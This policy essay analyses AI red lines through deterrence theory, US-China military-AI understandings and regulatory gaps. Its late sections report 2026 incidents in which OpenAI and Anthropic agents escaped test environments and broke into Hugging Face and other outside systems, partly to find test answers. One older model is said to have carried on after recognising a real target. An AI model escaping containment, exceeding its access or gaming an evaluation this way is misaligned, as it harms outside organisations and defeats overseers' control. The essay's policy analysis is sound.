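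State legislators could do something similar for civilian models. When independent audits begin in Illinois in 2028, auditors should be able to tell whether a company followed its own framework. But unless someone sets a public standard before then, they will have little basis for judging whether the framework was strict enough.

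## Whether red lines hold

Anyone who declares a red line expects it to change someone else's behaviour. For that to happen, the other side has to know what would cross the line. It also has to believe that others would notice a crossing, that a response would follow, and that the response would cost more than the crossing was worth. A rival that weighs costs against benefits will hold back if:

G < d × r × C

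G is what the rival gains by crossing, d is the probability of detection, r is the probability of a response after detection, and C is the harm the response does to the rival. Suppose G is 10, C is 100 and d is 0.5. If the rival puts r at 0.1, it expects to lose 0.5 × 0.1 × 100 = 5, which is less than it gains, so it crosses. If it puts r at 0.3, it expects to lose 15 and holds back. The break-even point is 0.2, so a punishment ten times larger than the gain fails to deter a rival that thinks a response is less likely than that.

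Clarity has no separate symbol because it affects d and r. If the boundary is vague, the rival can deny having crossed it, and a government that would rather not respond can accept that claim.

The rival must also expect better treatment if it complies. Thomas Schelling, the economist who did much to found deterrence theory, stressed that a threat needs this assurance. If there is a chance f of punishment even without a crossing, the condition becomes:

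G < (d × r − f) × C

With r at 0.3 and f at 0.1, the right-hand side falls from 15 to 5, and deterrence fails again. This problem arises in technology policy. If Beijing expects American export controls whatever its laboratories do, the threat of controls gives it little reason to respect a red line on AI.

### Going around the line

Rivals often work around a red line rather than obey it or openly defy it. Daniel Altman, an American political scientist, argues in *Advancing without Attacking* (2018) that states in a crisis look for gaps in each other's red lines and use them to take what they can. A red line can be exploited this way if it is arbitrary, imprecise, incomplete or hard to verify.

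His main case is the Berlin blockade of 1948. Soviet forces closed the roads, railways and canals into West Berlin, and Western troops could have reopened them only by risking a fight. The Americans and British flew supplies in, which left the Soviets to choose between shooting down aircraft and letting the supplies through. Both sides took major steps without crossing the other's line against the use of force.

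Altman also found that since 1918 states have seized territory outright more than a hundred times, usually in small pieces, and obtained it through threats little more than a dozen times. A quick seizure leaves the other side to decide whether reversing it is worth a war.

Once a model's weights are published, no later threat can bring the copies back. Compute thresholds have the gaps that Altman describes. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations is arbitrary, because a model just below it is about as capable as one just above. Outsiders can also seldom verify which side of the threshold a model is on.

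### Syria's chemical weapons

On 20 August 2012 President Obama said that the United States would consider "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized" in Syria's civil war a red line. He did not specify how many weapons would cross it or how he would respond. By June 2013 his officials had concluded that Syrian forces had used sarin, a nerve agent, on a small scale, and they promised the opposition more support. On 21 August a much larger sarin attack near Damascus killed more than 1,400 people, by the US government's count.

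Obama prepared air strikes on Syria, then decided to ask Congress for approval first. Congress looked likely to refuse. Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical arsenal instead, and the strikes never took place.

In his 2026 essay *China's Red Line Inflation Problem*, the economist Stephen Roach calls this a failed test of American credibility. He thinks a working red line needs clarity, attribution (someone to determine whether the line was crossed), consequences, and authority, by which he means domestic backing for the response. Obama's problem was mostly authority. A rival that can see a leader lacks votes at home will lower its estimate of r, however firmly the leader speaks.

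The threat failed to prevent the attack but helped to win a concession afterwards. By mid-2014 Syria had handed over about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals, probably more than bombing would have destroyed.

It did not end chemical attacks. After another sarin attack in April 2017, President Trump fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian airbase, but Syrian forces used chlorine a year later. By then Syria had good reason to expect a response, so r was no longer the obvious weakness. Damage to an airbase was probably too small a loss to deter a government fighting for its survival.

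### Declaring too many lines

Roach accuses China of "red-line inflation". In 2022 Xi gave President Biden China's four red lines, from Taiwan to the right to development. At the 2026 summit in Beijing, he emphasized Taiwan much more. Roach asks what that means for the other three. If they matter less, rivals may test them, but if all four are absolute, there is little left to negotiate and any compromise looks like surrender. He finds American red lines looser and more easily stretched by domestic politics, but thinks China has the worse problem.

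Failing to enforce a minor line can weaken a major one. Suppose a rival thinks a government is equally likely to be firm, responding to 60 percent of detected crossings, or bluffing, responding to 5 percent. The rival's initial estimate of r is about 0.33. After one detected crossing of the minor line goes unpunished, Bayes' rule lowers the estimate to 0.21. After a second, it falls to 0.13, below the 0.2 needed in the earlier example, even though the rival has not tested the major line.

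That calculation assumes that rivals judge each of a government's red lines partly by how it enforced the others. The political scientist Daryl Press doubts this. In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), he examined crises before the Second World War and during the Cold War and found that leaders judged a threat by the other side's power and interests at the time, not by its record of keeping its word. On that view, China could let a dispute over human rights pass without making others doubt its threats over Taiwan.

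A reader who replied to Roach sees the four lines as layers of one demand, that the United States accept China as a sovereign system. This view explains why Beijing won't rank the lines, but it doesn't make them easier to enforce.

Of China's red lines, the right to development is the one that bears on frontier technology, and Washington has arguably been crossing it since it restricted sales of advanced chips in 2022. China was slow to respond, but in 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need. In the truce that followed, the United States suspended a new rule extending its export restrictions to subsidiaries of listed companies. China had made further restrictions riskier for the United States, but the main chip controls it had first objected to stayed in place.

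### The case for vagueness

Diplomats sometimes leave a red line vague on purpose. The United States has never said definitively whether it would fight for Taiwan, partly to deter a Chinese invasion without encouraging Taiwan to declare independence. A rival can also infer from a precise line what it can safely do. In January 1950 Secretary of State Dean Acheson described an American defence perimeter in the Pacific that left out South Korea, and North Korea invaded in June, though historians disagree about how much the speech mattered.

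A vague red line can deter a rival more than a clear one or less, depending on how much the rival gains from each step. In the earlier example, with a 0.5 chance of detection and a 0.3 chance of a response, a crossing carries an expected penalty of 15. Suppose the rival can advance in five small steps. If the line is clear and only the fifth step crosses it, the rival takes four steps without penalty and stops. If the line is vague and each step has a 10 percent chance of counting as a crossing, each step carries an expected penalty of 1.5. The rival then takes no steps if each is worth 1, and all five if each is worth 2.

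A vague red line deters a rival that gains little from each step, but not a determined one. Frontier AI looks more like the second case, because each increase in capability can be worth billions of dollars and no single release seems to cross the line.

A government can also keep the boundary clear but leave its response vague. This suits technology better because an engineer needs to know what to avoid building, but not whether the penalty would be a fine or a ban. The drawback is that officials who have not committed to a specific response find it easier to do nothing, and companies may come to count on that.

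### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. This is the best-known limit on AI that the American and Chinese leaders share. It binds both governments and specifies a decision, but it is a weak red line because neither government can inspect the other's command software and neither threatened a response.

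The red line on human control of nuclear weapons may hold anyway, because neither government wants a computer to start a nuclear war and openly crossing the line would gain them almost nothing. The temptation is to use AI in early warning or planning, where it saves minutes. A president who has six minutes to decide and approves whatever a machine recommends has only formal control. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute noted this February that both countries showed signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

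### China's arms control white paper

A year after the nuclear statement, China set out its wider position in the State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025). The fourth chapter has parts on outer space, cyberspace and military AI, and some come much closer to stating a red line than others.

China wants a binding treaty on space and points to the draft that it and Russia submitted in 2008 and revised in 2014. The draft would forbid placing weapons in orbit. American officials have long objected that it lacks a means of verification and doesn't cover missiles fired at satellites from the ground. Both are among the gaps on Altman's list.

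The cyber section is closer to a deterrent threat. China says it is building the ability to trace attacks and collect evidence, and will take "all necessary measures" against attacks on its critical infrastructure. The forbidden target is fairly clear, but China does not specify how it would respond.

The section on military AI doesn't specify how violations would be detected or what the response would be. It calls for humans to take ultimate responsibility and for all relevant weapons systems to be "under human control to prevent unauthorized actions". It denies that China is or will be in an AI arms race, and in the same sentence says that China is advancing its "military intelligence", which here means the use of AI in its forces. Other governments can't test the denial, because a country can describe even a large build-up of military AI as modernisation.

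In *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai reads the chapter as an attempt to shape international rules. He worries about "entanglement", in which one system serves both civilian and military purposes, or both nuclear and conventional ones. A cyberattack on a satellite ground station, meant to disrupt ordinary communications, might also damage nuclear command. The attacker could then cross the most dangerous line without realising it.

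### What the experts proposed

Jiang and Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, published separate proposals in September 2026. Both proposals are part of a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Sisson would allow only people to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would forbid AI to decide on nuclear use or attack nuclear command systems by itself, and would also protect energy, finance and healthcare. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries can't use the same words for different degrees of machine autonomy.

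A victim would struggle to enforce these lines because they depend on who made the decision. A hospital network that goes down looks the same whether an officer ordered the attack or an AI agent exceeded its instructions. A ban on attacking certain targets by any means would be easier to enforce. Jiang's policy brief partly takes this approach, suggesting that both countries promise not to attack AI systems within each other's nuclear command. It also proposes banning drones from carrying nuclear weapons. That limit is physical, but an outsider can't easily see what a drone is carrying.

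Jiang's proposed military hotline would address the problem of attribution, because one government could tell the other that an operation was accidental or still under investigation. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University questions how useful the existing hotline is. Chinese officials did not answer American calls about the spy balloon in February 2023, and she thinks Beijing may need days to agree on a response. Automated cyber exchanges could be over in minutes. If the call is answered, a hotline might still prevent a second round of retaliation.

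Neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals when they appeared, but their leaders soon adopted some of the same ideas. At the White House on 24 September, Xi urged human control of AI and Trump resisted curbs, according to the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two nevertheless agreed to create an AI safety channel.

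Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that both had agreed that advanced AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", as quoted in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026). This is a real step because it covers far more than nuclear weapons. But *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. Nobody has said what makes an action "major", and a swarm of small autonomous strikes might not count.

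### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

In September 2025, during the annual gathering of leaders at the United Nations, more than 200 scientists, politicians and other public figures issued the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, were among them. The signatories asked governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026.

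The signatories offered examples of possible limits, such as keeping AI away from nuclear launch decisions, but left governments to choose the list. This made the statement easier to sign but left the hardest work undone, since people who agree that limits are necessary may disagree about which ones. The deadline was very ambitious by the standards of arms control. Governments spent more than a decade negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention, even though it covers substances that inspectors can physically sample.

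The American government objected to the whole idea, and the same week Michael Kratsios, Trump's technology adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. By late November 2026, Washington and Beijing had the planned safety channel and the Shenzhen understanding. Neither is the enforceable agreement the signatories wanted, and an agreement without those two governments would leave out most of the leading AI developers.

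### When AI agents left their test environments

An incident in 2026 also tested companies' limits. On 16 July the model-sharing site Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible. It had been measuring the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased prototype, with some safeguards deliberately turned off. The models got out of an isolated test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems to find the answers to the test.

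Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a check of 141,006 of the company's own test runs found that Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations. The company blamed a test environment wrongly left connected to the internet. Anthropic had told the models that they were offline, so they mostly assumed the real systems were part of the exercise. One older model continued after recognising that its target was real, while the newest one stopped. Meta also disclosed unauthorised access by its agents.

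Several limits already existed that might have applied:

| Limit | Did the incidents cross it? |
|---|---|
| The Beijing scientists' line against autonomous cyberattack | Partly. Agents attacked real systems by themselves, but the known losses were small |
| OpenAI's "critical" level for cyber risk | Unclear. Sol was working with a stronger prototype |
| Human control, in China's AI Safety Governance Framework | Arguably, but the Framework is only guidance |
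| California's duty to report critical safety incidents | No, according to state officials |
| California's computer-access law | In dispute, in a lawsuit against OpenAI |
| The EU's duty to assess and reduce systemic risk | The European Commission has not decided |

California recognises four kinds of reportable AI incident, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). Three require actual harm, such as physical injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI's case might meet any one of the fourth kind's conditions without meeting all of them. New York and Illinois use the same definition.

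Arnold and Llerena object that nobody can tell whether an incident shows deception or greater risk until someone investigates it, and that reports are meant to enable that investigation. They want laws to cover unexpected events and security failures before anyone gets hurt, including those involving unreleased models. A state official told a hearing in August that the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, believes that his earlier, stricter bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the hack. OpenAI opposed that bill but now wants the weaker law toughened, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

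### Who noticed, and who told

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and OpenAI says its security team also found the unusual activity. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) complained that OpenAI had seemingly failed to catch it in real time. Anthropic's record on detection was worse. The earliest of its three incidents dated from April, but it found them all only in late July, after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. The two victims it initially reached had noticed nothing.

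Of the three victims whose experience is known, one detected the intrusion. Three cases are far too few to estimate d, but they give little reason to think that outsiders would catch most such incidents. Regulators learned of these incidents mainly because the companies and Hugging Face published them.

Voluntary disclosure also has limits. OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, study the agents' behaviour, but Mission Local reports that the groups agreed to look at only 18 days and not to assess how well the company handled the failure. OpenAI had seen irregular activity as early as May. Representative Greg Casar asked the company for its logs and called its reply "insufficient".

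Arnold and Llerena add that a company that volunteers information attracts more scrutiny than one that keeps quiet. If regulators mostly punish failures that companies report themselves, they discourage reporting more than they discourage the failures.

### What would make a company more careful

Nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic seems to have decided to break into another company, so the condition for deterring a deliberate crossing doesn't quite fit. What a company does decide is how much to spend on isolating and monitoring its models. If extra precautions cost K and lower the chance of an escape from p₀ to p₁, the threat of punishment makes them worth buying when:

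K < (p₀ − p₁) × d × r × C

The EU could fine a hypothetical company with $20 billion in annual sales up to 3 percent of those sales, or $600 million. If better isolation cut the chance of an escape from 30 to 10 percent, and d and r were 0.5 and 0.3 as before, the right-hand side would be 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3 × $600 million = $18 million. Isolation that cost more than that would not pay for itself through avoided fines.

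Companies have other reasons to take care, including protecting their customers and their own servers. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on the day it found the first signs of trouble, and OpenAI accepted slower research while it tightened its controls, though no regulator had ordered either step.

### The American response

Washington reacted mostly with questions. A White House official said Kratsios had been briefed and was monitoring the situation, according to a news report on Rep. Ted Lieu's website. Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed a "kill switch" bill under which the Commerce Department would accredit outside auditors. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump under bipartisan fire after OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents go rogue* describes bipartisan criticism of the administration's limited response.

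The government's responses in June and July depended more on the available law than on the danger. In June, it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models after a reported bypass of one model's safeguards. In July, it did not intervene after AI agents entered the systems of real organisations. Export law gave officials a quick way to keep foreigners from using a model, but they had no equally convenient tool against an American company whose model escaped in a test.

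Existing hacking law may not fill the gap. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) found no clear-cut answer under current rules. Computer crime laws were written for people who intend to break in, and when an AI agent does so, it is hard to say who intended it. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a campaign group, sued OpenAI in California on 29 September. It seeks no damages, only a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

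The next day, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The subcommittee's Republican chairman, Josh Hawley, said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had declined to appear. Hawley proposed an ordinary liability rule: "if you break it, you pay for it." Under that rule, courts would not have to determine what a model intended. The rule would do less to address an escape that did its victim very little harm but showed that the next one could be much worse. California's attorney general has also opened an investigation.

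### The European dispute over research

The European Commission has moved more slowly than the White House did in June, but it has a law written for the purpose. Its AI Office gained enforcement powers over the most capable models on 2 August. The Commission says its scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October. Five days later Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the Office had begun sending formal requests for information.

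The Office sent requests to both OpenAI and Anthropic after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the requests cover security, including whether companies run their models in environments the models can't break out of. Virkkunen's phrase about human direction is close to Xi's, but her office can fine a company that ignores it.

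Whether it can do so here depends on an exemption. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company puts a model on the market. Some lawyers say this settles the matter because the agents escaped during tests. The exemption spares laboratories from meeting product rules for every experiment, and the Commission would be rewriting the law if it ignored the exemption.

The Commission can reasonably reply that the Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The companies never intended such a test, but their agents ended up in real systems. Two of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5, had already been released to selected partners in June, so the dates of the individual test runs could matter.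 The Commission's argument is weakest for OpenAI's prototype, which the company says it never planned to release.

Stanciuc (2026) wrote on 6 December, in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, that formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January. The Commission also wants to know whether the agents reached any organisation based in the EU. If the Commission loses on the exemption, European law would do little to constrain a powerful model during the period when its developer knows least about what it can do.

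### The Chinese response

No Chinese regulator had an obvious way to punish two American companies that don't offer their models in China. Chinese experts have used the incidents to argue for stronger rules at home. Hu Naying, who works on safety governance at the state institute CAICT, wrote in a Xinhua newspaper on 28 October that the cases don't prove a general loss of control or show that AI has a will of its own. She cautioned that in some tests the safeguards that ordinary users would meet had been switched off.

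Hu still takes the behaviour seriously. CAICT reproduced some of it in its own tests, where certain frontier models exceeded their authority and attacked real systems under particular conditions. She wants companies to report incidents, test highly autonomous models independently before release, and retest them after giving them new tools or permissions. She adds that telling a model not to use the internet is no substitute for disconnecting it.

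These proposals would fill a gap in China's rules similar to the one in Europe's. China's binding Measures on generative AI don't cover models that a laboratory keeps in-house. If an agent escaped from a Chinese company's internal test and entered someone else's network, the intrusion could violate the country's cybersecurity laws, but the Measures would not have required the company to contain the agent.
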